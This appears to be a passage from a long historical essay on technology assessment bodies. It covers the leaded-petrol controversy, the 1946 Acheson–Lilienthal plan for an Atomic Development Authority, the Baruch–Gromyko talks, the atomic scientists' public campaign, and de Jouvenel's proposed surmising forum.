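# Institutions for assessing the risks of new technologies, from the Atomic Development Authority to the UN panel on AI

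## What a technology assessment body does

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, including unintended and long-term ones, to inform public decisions. An assessment body is an institution that judges those effects, whether or not it can also permit, forbid or own anything. Since 1945 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and legislators have proposed many such bodies, from a 1946 plan for an international authority over atomic energy to the United Nations' scientific panel on artificial intelligence. Governments set up some of them, tried others once and never created the rest.

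A technology assessment body supplies findings on which a regulator or legislature may act, whereas a regulator licenses drugs, caps emissions or orders products off the market. When the US Congress voted for an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, five years after a bill first proposed one, the policy magazine Resources warned readers not to expect too much, saying that assessment "can only illuminate, not replace" political choices. A single institution can both assess and regulate, but a government may regulate with very little assessment or make no rule after a thorough one.

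Assessors study what would follow if people used a device widely, whereas forecasters predict which devices will exist and when. Assessors therefore also have to ask what people would otherwise use. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a history of early research on invention, reproduces a 1945 definition by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan. He defined the effect of an invention as what remains after subtracting what people would have done with its substitutes. An assessor of a fuel additive, for example, also has to study the other additives.

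Safety testing is narrower still. A tester asks whether one product causes certain harms, most of them listed in advance. In *Technologies of Humility*, the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2003) points out that governments often leave such studies to the producers. Toxicity tests are still based on the assumption that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. Firms do screen their own inventions, and drug makers, according to Resources, discard large numbers of substances for each one they adopt. But a firm has little reason to study harm that falls on strangers or builds up from the products of a whole industry. An assessor can also point out useful technologies that are neglected because no single producer could keep the profits for long.

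### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a difficulty that every assessor faces. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have built plants, customers have bought equipment that depends on the technology, and both will defend it.

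Leaded petrol is a well-documented example. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in its new high-performance engine. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead prevented it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first warning to 1922, when a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had done so very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

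In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost every motorist would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed the danger. The conference lasted less than seven hours. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, and in 1926 reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. Its members added that longer exposure might produce chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". It did lapse, and for the next forty years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, conducted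 and paid for all the research on it.

The contrary evidence came from outside the field. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors regarded as normal were far above natural levels. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues published evidence that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already ordered a phased reduction of lead in petrol in December 1973, and an appeal court upheld the order in 1976 after the manufacturers sued. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

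Scientists suspected the harm from leaded petrol in 1922 and showed it between 1965 and 1979, and the US government acted between 1973 and 1995. Needleman took part in this dispute as well as writing its history, but *Lead in petrol* (1990), published in a World Health Organization journal, also reports that leaded petrol was evaluated in the 1920s and adopted despite warnings from experts on lead.

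Delay had made lead more expensive to control, or at least had let opponents claim a higher cost. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. When the agency proposed to remove it, during the oil shortage of 1973, it estimated that doing so would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day; an industry advertisement put the figure at one million. The regulators were lucky that General Motors had decided in 1970 to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, because this gave the largest car maker its own reason to want the additive gone.

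The case fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma less neatly, because physicians had known since antiquity that lead was a poison. But in 1925 nobody had proof that small amounts in street air did harm, and the industry's speakers put the burden of proof on the people who suspected it. Early knowledge of a risk is often only a reasonable suspicion, so the response depends heavily on the rule for acting on suspicions. One such rule is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm.

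Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. In this case, alcohol was an option. In 1921 Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel to his fellow engineers, though alcohol was expensive at two dollars a gallon. By 1925, when General Motors had money invested in lead, he and his superior were denying that any alternative existed. The Surgeon General had meant the Washington conference to spend days on alternatives, but it never reached them.

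*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats the dilemma as real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Governments have done fairly well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant; where engineers can build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation; and where the danger lies in the research itself. They have done worse with unfamiliar causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. Even lead, a familiar pollutant and so one of the easier cases, took half a century to control. The article also finds that technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance and has tended to drift towards easier questions or into mere procedure.

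An assessment body can also err by raising a false alarm. The European Environment Agency published Needleman and Gee's history in a series on early warnings, and it acknowledges that most cases in the series are warnings that nobody heeded. Ignored warnings that proved right cannot show how often warnings are right. The agency added a study of false alarms to the second volume.

### Facts and values

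Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power has been a success because the Chernobyl accident of 1986 will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A reader who gives weight to evacuated towns, or to the chance of one very large disaster, could accept both figures and still reject that conclusion.

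The assessment of leaded petrol depended on the same kind of choice. Industry scientists measured harm by counting deaths and cases of severe brain damage. By that count the public was safe. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, told the 1925 conference that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, and none had come to light. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, objected that counting deaths left out survivors' disabilities. Needleman later studied the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found an average loss of about five IQ points. The manufacturers called that small, but a shift of five points across a whole population roughly doubles the number of severely handicapped children and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones. Measuring lead and IQ cannot settle whether a loss without symptoms, too slight to notice in any one child, counts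 as poisoning.

Choosing a standard of proof is also a value judgment. In the 1980s the British government asked a Medical Research Council panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing British children "obvious harm". The council's advisers reported in 1988 that they could not conclude that current urban levels were "definitely harmful". Erik Millstone, in a supplement to Needleman and Gee's history, observes that the panel would have given a rather different answer if it had been asked for the lowest exposure with any detectable adverse effect. By asking for proof, ministers had already decided that a needless ban was worse than continued exposure, although the panel's answer looked like a scientific finding.

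Jasanoff found the pattern throughout the work of expert committees. To set a limit on an airborne poison, for example, a committee may have to define the "maximally exposed person", and so decide whose exposure matters. "Claims of objectivity hide the exercise of judgment," she writes, and the public never gets to debate that judgement. Some findings are still matters of fact. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, regardless of people's views on the ban. But an assessor who does not state which harms the study covered and what standard of proof it used has made a political decision on other people's behalf.

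### Five questions for any design

Anyone who sets up an assessment body has to settle five things:

1. Who chooses the subject?
2. Who judges?
3. Does the body separate facts from values?
4. What power does the finding have?
5. What is the public to learn or do?

The choice of subject can decide the outcome, as it did in 1925, when the conference considered lead and not alcohol. If the legislature that pays for the body also picks its topics, at least some legislators will want the answers. But Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005) argue in *The Future of Technology Assessment* that such a body will hesitate to raise matters inconvenient to the party in power. An independent body can raise any subject, but politicians can ignore it. Early warning, which means telling decision-makers about a probable harm while there is still time to act, suffers most under political control, because this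 year's problems crowd out those of the next decade.

The people who assess a technology are ideally supposed to have what the political scientist Bruce Bimber called "neutral competence", which usually means that they know the subject and favour no particular policy. Such people can be hard to find. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation when he declared its product safe, and a week earlier he had privately written that he shared a colleague's worries about it. Some designers have therefore looked beyond committees of specialists to legislators, ordinary citizens, or opposed advocates arguing before a neutral panel. Jasanoff cautions that citizens may lack the knowledge and money to use the opportunity, or may join only after others have decided which options to consider.

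A technology assessment body can try to report only facts, or it can discuss values openly and show readers where they enter the analysis. Facts alone, however neutrally presented, are not enough for lawmakers. Rodemeyer and colleagues stress that lawmakers need analysis fitted to the decision in front of them, and nobody can write that without some view of what the decision is for.

Assessment bodies differ in how much power their findings have. The 1926 committee could only make recommendations. It asked for proper regulations, but after the Public Health Service suggested a maximum dose of lead and the Ethyl Corporation immediately agreed to it, the pressure for binding rules disappeared. A body at the other extreme might have the power to license, forbid or own a technology. Decision-makers cannot easily ignore such a body, but everyone with money at stake has a reason to fight over who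 sits on it.

The last question is the easiest to neglect. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead, hoped in 1925 for "a blaze of publicity" on the committee's work, but the public learned rather little. The manufacturer kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising its product. In Britain an informed public made a difference. A large public campaign was under way and an election was close when a royal commission recommended in 1983 that all new cars run on unleaded petrol, and the government accepted within half an hour.

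### Before and after 1945

Proposals to study inventions ahead of their effects are older than the atomic bomb. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, held that institutions adapt more slowly than machines change, and called the gap "cultural lag". He distinguished the use of an invention from its social effect. One person driving through a city has no particular effect, he wrote, but tens of thousands of drivers meeting at a crossroads cause injuries, which lead to a movement to prevent them. Such effects cause further effects, first in industry, then in government and the family, and finally in people's beliefs. Later effects in this chain have more causes besides the invention, so they are harder to attribute to it.

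Ogburn directed the research for the National Resources Committee's *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937), the first major public attempt in the United States to anticipate the effects of inventions over the next 10 to 25 years. Time's *Whither Technology?* put its length at 450,000 words. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article on the report, lists the thirteen inventions the committee named for immediate study, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. The committee asked whether the South's surplus labour would flood the cities of the North and West, and whether governments would plan in time. It wanted a permanent board to monitor new inventions and coordinate the country's many planning boards.

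The committee thought that inventions came into use slowly enough, in Ogburn's words, "to permit time for study and planning". For 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, the average time from first working model or patent to practical use was 24 years. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use 12 more, about half a century in all. Collingridge later saw a danger in this long interval, because the harms may appear only towards its end.

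Atomic energy was not among the thirteen. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. That same year, the engineer and presidential adviser Vannevar Bush proposed that the government keep funding research in peacetime and let scientists choose the aims. As this policy took hold, the government began funding technologies that it might also have to assess. In 1972, Resources attributed the new public interest in assessment to modern technology's potential for calamities on a very large scale and to the cost of screening for them, which was often too high for anyone but a government.

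## The Atomic Development Authority and the atomic scientists' public campaign

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the University of Chicago sent the US Secretary of War an early warning about the weapon. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the secret programme to build the bomb, and the physicist James Franck chaired their committee. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, traces their work to a briefing on 2 June, when the laboratory's staff heard what the government's advisers had concluded.

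In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) opposed dropping the bomb on a city without first demonstrating it elsewhere. They also argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy, and that governments would have to agree on "effective international control of the means of nuclear warfare" to avoid an arms race (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). They disclaimed any wish to "speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy" (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists).

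The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later. But governments moved fast on international control. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada endorsed it in November 1945, and on 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, consisting of the Security Council's members and Canada. The commission was to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect countries that kept the rules from those that broke them.

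The commission could only make proposals, and the American government wanted to have one ready for it. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that handed the work to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Another was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric. They worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own most of what it assessed.

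### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea that governments should outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. They had started from that idea, which was also many people's first thought in 1945.

The first difficulty in controlling atomic energy was that a power programme and a bomb programme need the same mines and much the same plants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many plans for international control started from this overlap. If a treaty let countries run such plants only for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to find out what the owner intended to do with the product.

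It would take an estimated 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at a single diffusion plant, where uranium gas is enriched by passing through porous barriers. They would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. They also thought Americans would resent foreign officials prying into their factories as much as anyone else would.

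Inspectors who only inspected would also fall behind in technical knowledge. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an evader would hide the discoveries that made evasion possible.

But the consultants gave most weight to rivalry. If each country could lawfully produce bomb material, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat. Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, but they wanted arrangements that would leave much less to inspect.

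### Ownership as an alarm

The consultants proposed giving the Authority the sole legal right to carry out "intrinsically dangerous" work. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. Inspectors still have to find the mine, but they no longer have to prove a motive. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light".

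This depended on uranium being the only substance that can sustain a chain reaction and is found in nature in any quantity. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that both metals occurred in high concentrations only under special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to survey. The consultants claimed only that this would hold for a decade or two, and thought it would be easier to add new materials to a working system than to set one up.

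The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants and stockpiles by force, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading them among countries so that none could gain much by seizing those on its soil. The other countries would have similar plants, and the one that seized its own would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The consultants saw this as protection in case the whole plan collapsed. It was also the part of the plan that most disadvantaged the United States, which had all such plants in 1946, because several countries would have the means to make bombs if the Authority failed.

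### The line between safe and dangerous

The consultants feared that a monopoly over everything atomic, though simpler to define, would "chafe" and that the plan would lose its support. So they reserved for the Authority only work that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. These problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making the weapon itself.

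| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium-235 | The Authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The Authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
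| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Nations, firms and universities | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence and some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

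The entries for reactors depended on "denaturing", which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element, such as uranium-235 with uranium-238. The mixture no longer explodes readily but still works in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes because they behave alike chemically. Power reactors would have been classed as dangerous without denaturing. The consultants estimated that denaturing could open about half of all atomic power to national and private operators. The Authority would generate the other half as a by-product of making the fuel.

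*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort, and that new discoveries might change this assessment. Readers noticed the promise more than the caveats. *Time* called the passage on denaturing both "cryptic" and the "heart & soul" of the report. Outsiders could not check the claim because the technical details were secret.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, therefore convened twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer and another of the five consultants. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. They explained that some denatured materials could still make a weapon, though a much weaker one. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a country already had a secret plant, it would be unwise to count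 on even one year. They concluded that denaturing was helpful but "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

Their correction weakened the case for leaving power reactors to nations, though not the case for the Authority owning the mines. A licensed reactor was safe only if the Authority could be confident that no hidden separation plant existed, and the consultants had hoped to reduce the need to search for hidden plants. Plutonium later proved the harder problem, when the US government disclosed in 1977 that it had exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

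### Why the Authority had to do research

The consultants wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed" and that an agency unable to redraw it could not "deserve confidence". They concluded that the Authority had to run its own laboratories and plants and be the first to know of any advance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* even assigned the Authority research on atomic explosives, because only the "best informed agency" could tell which activities had become dangerous.

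Development work would also attract better staff than policing and make inspection less intrusive. An engineer who visited a licensed reactor to give advice would see more than an auditor would. The designers of a new plant could choose a layout that made theft easy to detect.

One of their forecasts shows why they wanted constant review. They wrote that people might never learn to duplicate on earth the conditions in which the sun fuses hydrogen. In 1952 the United States set off a fusion explosion, using a fission bomb to create the heat. Controlling uranium would still have controlled the new weapon, which needed a fission bomb to ignite it.

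An obvious weakness of the design as a model for assessment is that the Authority would have judged the safety of an industry that it was also supposed to promote and would largely have owned. The consultants treated this combination as a strength and wanted a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They left open whether the member governments, a UN organ or the Authority's own managers would decide a disputed reclassification.

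### Baruch, Gromyko and the failure of the talks

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority, its control of dangerous work and its duty to lead in research. Baruch told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

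Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, which countries would agree on in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He reasoned that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

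The consultants had relied on the warning and left other nations to respond "alone or in concert". Baruch reasonably argued that a warning is of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond. But under any voting rule, punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant war. Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto therefore added little security and gave Moscow a clear reason to reject the plan.

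Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) based on atomic energy. Governments would promise not to make or use such weapons and would destroy existing stocks, which only the United States then had, within three months. The ban was close to the outlawry that the consultants had rejected in March. A second proposal dealt with exchanging scientific information and controlling peaceful uses. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report, records Gromyko's argument that no country could keep the secret for ever.

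The two plans put the same steps in opposite orders, so they differed on which country would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could verify that others had done the same. That autumn, the commission's scientific committee, which had Soviet members, reported that it saw no technical reason why control should be impossible.

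At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the Soviet Union's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and it also would not surrender its veto. The United States, which was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, would not give up its bombs without adequate controls. The plan was dead by early 1947, though debate continued into 1948.

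A better American offer might also have failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's personal files, most of them about the negotiations of late 1946. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were rushing to build a bomb.

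Little of the proposed Authority survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957. The agency promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy, as the Authority would have done, and its inspectors check that countries do not divert material to weapons. But it has no monopoly over mines, enrichment plants or reactors, which remain under national control. The consultants had seen "no prospect" of success for roughly this arrangement. They were right that inspectors can miss a country determined to evade them, as they did in Iraq before 1991, but they were too pessimistic about inspection in general, since most countries under inspection have never built a bomb.

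### The scientists' campaign

The government had published the consultants' report, at 20 cents a copy, as a starting point for "informed public discussion". Scientists from the bomb programme had already begun their own discussion, and early in 1946 they and others published *One World or None*, a collection of essays on the bomb. Einstein's chapter called for a "supranational organization" strong enough to make war impossible for any country. The book sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

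In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement. He telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans asking for $200,000 to teach the public that "a new type of thinking is essential", as a New York Times article records in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line May 25, 1946*. By November the target had risen to $1,000,000. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) lists the six "statements of fact" that the money was to spread:

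1. Countries can now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs will become more destructive.
2. No military defence against them exists, and nobody should expect one.
3. Other nations can rediscover the American processes by themselves.
4. Preparing for atomic war is futile, and trying to do so would ruin the social order.
5. If war breaks out, the bombs will be used and will destroy civilisation.
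6. The only solution is international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

Physicists were authorities on how bombs worked and whether other countries could build them, but not on what civil defence would do to society. The claim that international control was the only solution was a political judgment, and listing it as a fact hid the reasoning behind it. Someone could accept everything the scientists said about the weapon and still prefer to deter an enemy by keeping a larger stock of bombs.

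Einstein (1947) gave the reasoning behind the campaign in a letter asking for donations. He wrote that scientists had a duty to explain "the simple facts of atomic energy", and he trusted that "an informed citizenry will act for life and not death".

Within a year of its founding, the committee was gloomy about its progress. Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) reported from a meeting in Princeton that Harold Urey, a chemist and the committee's vice-chairman, saw no prospect of success in the UN talks. He thought the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of bombs in eight years, or sooner if it was lucky, and that war would then be inevitable. The members now called for a world government, which was even harder to achieve than the Authority had been. Money was also short. That December, a Berkeley group from the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education wrote to Urey that it had planned to expand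 its work before learning how limited the funds were.

### What Americans knew and wanted in 1946

Social scientists were meanwhile testing whether people who knew the facts supported control. A committee of the Social Science Research Council planned the study, and two foundations paid for it through Cornell University. Researchers interviewed people in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Each time they combined an ordinary opinion poll with an "intensive" survey, in which people also explained their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the full findings in 310 pages. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart (1948) turned them into a short book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age*.

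Eberhart (1947) summarised the intensive surveys for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that members of the scientists' movement had founded. By August, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, and almost all of them stressed its destructive power. Yet a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as vague as working for peace, and neither could one in five of those who said they had voted in 1944.

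On some points the public already agreed with the scientists. Only 2 per cent thought other countries could never make the bomb, and only 5 per cent thought they would need ten years or "a long time", though at least a quarter had no idea. But only a quarter said there was no defence against the bomb, while well over a third expected the United States to invent one before any other country had the bomb. Opinion may still have moved somewhat towards the scientists' view since autumn 1945, when 53 per cent told Gallup that the country could develop protection, according to Lyons in *The Gallup Brain*. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

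People who had heard of the United Nations were then asked about giving it control of the bomb, and they were overwhelmingly opposed. Most of the opponents had just said that other countries could develop the bomb fairly soon, so knowing that the monopoly was temporary did not lead them to support UN control. Many described the bomb as a guarantee of peace because nobody would dare to attack its owner.

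Half the respondents said that they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter said that they were worried. Just one in seven of the unworried explained this by denying the danger. The others mostly said that they could do nothing about it, left such matters to the government, or had their own affairs to attend to, like one man who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples and saw no need to think about the bomb.

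Most people took UN control to mean handing a secret to foreigners, and few could have described a plan for international ownership of mines, so these answers do not show that the public had considered the Authority and rejected it. In general, people approved of the United Nations and agreed that it should be able to settle disputes between the United States and other countries. But they also distrusted the Soviet Union, and on specific questions they judged by American interests as they saw them.

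The surveys suggest that the organisers of the million-dollar appeal were concentrating on the wrong problem, though the surveys came before the appeal and cannot measure its effect. Eberhart warned that people would not necessarily become much more concerned if they were merely told again that other countries could build the bomb and that there was no defence. Books were also a poor way to reach them. Less than 1 per cent said they had learned most of what they knew about the bomb from books, whereas 85 per cent had a working radio.

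### Facts and fear

The historian Paul Boyer has criticised the scientists for trying to scare people into supporting control, and his *Fallout* (1998) shows that they did so deliberately. Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you". The office manager of a Chicago group advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* published an account of an imaginary atomic explosion whose radioactivity left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

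Some contemporaries objected. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could gain by cooperating. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that the public had heard little but "horror stories" for two years and called fear "an unreliable ally". In 1951 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had signed the Franck Report and edited the Bulletin, concluded that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the best way out.

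Boyer goes further and argues that the campaign probably increased support for building more bombs. Frightened people wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and in 1950 they overwhelmingly backed Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Boyer first published the essay in 1986 as a warning to the campaigners for a nuclear freeze, whose cause he shared.

The Cornell findings make this last argument doubtful. Most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb in August 1946, when only a quarter admitted they were worried about it. Trust in American science and suspicion of Moscow explain that preference without the scientists' campaign. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, which gave Americans a new reason to want a bigger one. The fear campaign may have had little effect.

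The scientists also have a fair defence, because the danger was real and they were right on the central technical points. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, two years after Urey had allowed eight years for building a stockpile. They could not have warned people honestly about atomic war without alarming some of them, and the philosopher Hans Jonas later defended fear as a guide to judgement. Even a fully persuaded American public could not have made Stalin accept the Authority.

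Fear did help change policy a decade later, by Boyer's account. In the 1950s people learned that bomb tests were spreading strontium-90, a radioactive substance that accumulated in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Campaigners used the alarm to press for a test ban, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The harm was already reaching people's homes, and the remedy was a single step that each government could take without giving up its weapons or control of its mines.

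## Two philosophers' proposals: Bertrand de Jouvenel and Hans Jonas

The atomic scientists had presented international control as the only solution and asked the public to support it. In the early 1960s the French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel saw a danger in that way of arguing. He wrote that a group in power could easily present its programme as required by the "needs of our time", and that everyone else would find it extremely hard to resist. In *Future of the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2018) traces the remark to his plan for a "surmising forum", a standing institution where experts would compare their forecasts in public.

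Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher in New York, worried about people not yet born, who could not take part in any such debate. He proposed a rule for deciding what to do when forecasts disagree but never designed a body to apply it.

### Debate before there is a programme

*The Surmising Forum*, a 1964 Spectator article written on behalf of de Jouvenel's Futuribles group, begins by describing how governments had started to make long-term policies, in areas such as education and traffic, that committed public money for years ahead. Only the executive could draw up such a programme, and its parts had to fit together. Parliament could not alter some of them without making the whole incoherent, so it could only accept or reject the programme. A government with a disciplined majority would usually win, and the decision often bound the next government as well.

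Jouvenel concluded that most of the freedom to choose existed before the government had a programme. Even if a minister appointed an able and impartial commission, outsiders could not discuss its report until it was published, which was too late. He wanted the public to "steal a march upon its government" by debating long-term problems continuously, so that any new commission would begin its work after a public discussion. Political parties could not run the forum, because the discussion had to be free of party ties.

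This is a political version of the dilemma of control that Collingridge described sixteen years later. The Futuribles group, however, thought that changing course became difficult as soon as ministers had committed themselves, which may be years before anyone builds anything.

De Jouvenel described the forum more fully in *The Art of Conjecture*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967. Specialists from very different fields would each bring a forecast, and the forum would combine these into more general ones. Its most obvious task was to work out the consequences of technical progress. He thought this necessary but insufficient, because an invention may make an effect possible without being its only cause.

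Combining forecasts would also expose contradictions. *Science politique et tâches de prévision*, de Jouvenel's paper for a congress in Geneva in September 1964, took an example from France between the wars. France had promised to fight if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. The only effective way to do so was to invade Germany, yet France equipped its army purely for defence. When Germany threw almost all its forces against Poland in 1939, the French army sat uselessly in its positions. The alliances and the army each made sense separately, and the mistake appeared only when someone compared them.

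De Jouvenel's other main example was the priorities of Heinrich Brüning, who became German chancellor in 1930. Brüning treated the budget deficit as the most urgent problem and cut spending severely. Over two years unemployment rose from three million to six million. The Nazis had 12 seats in parliament when he took office and won 230 soon after he left it. De Jouvenel argued that a political scientist who knew nothing about public finance could still have told Brüning that unemployment was the greater danger.

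Both examples rely on hindsight, although de Jouvenel insisted that people could see the mistakes at the time and had written about the French army in April 1939. His own judgement had been less reliable three years earlier. FARSIGHT's *Futures By Democracy or Design?* recounts how he interviewed Hitler in February 1936 and passed on Hitler's offer of friendship to France. German troops marched into the Rhineland a week after the interview appeared. His misjudgement is a fair argument for having forecasters contradict one another.

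De Jouvenel did not expect experts to be right very often, but he thought it was enough if they were wrong less often than the average politician. He also warned that political scientists were inclined to forecast calm because they were reasonable and law-abiding themselves. The men who made Hitler chancellor in 1933 had apparently believed that the constitution would restrain him, because it required a majority vote in the cabinet, where his party was a minority.

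De Jouvenel wanted forecasters to show how they had reached their conclusions. Otherwise people could only compare opinions and wait to see which proved right, which is no use for early warning. Readers and listeners would have to judge for themselves, because his forum, unlike the adversary hearings that American scientists later proposed, would not issue a ruling.

### A constitutional agency or a free trade in conjectures

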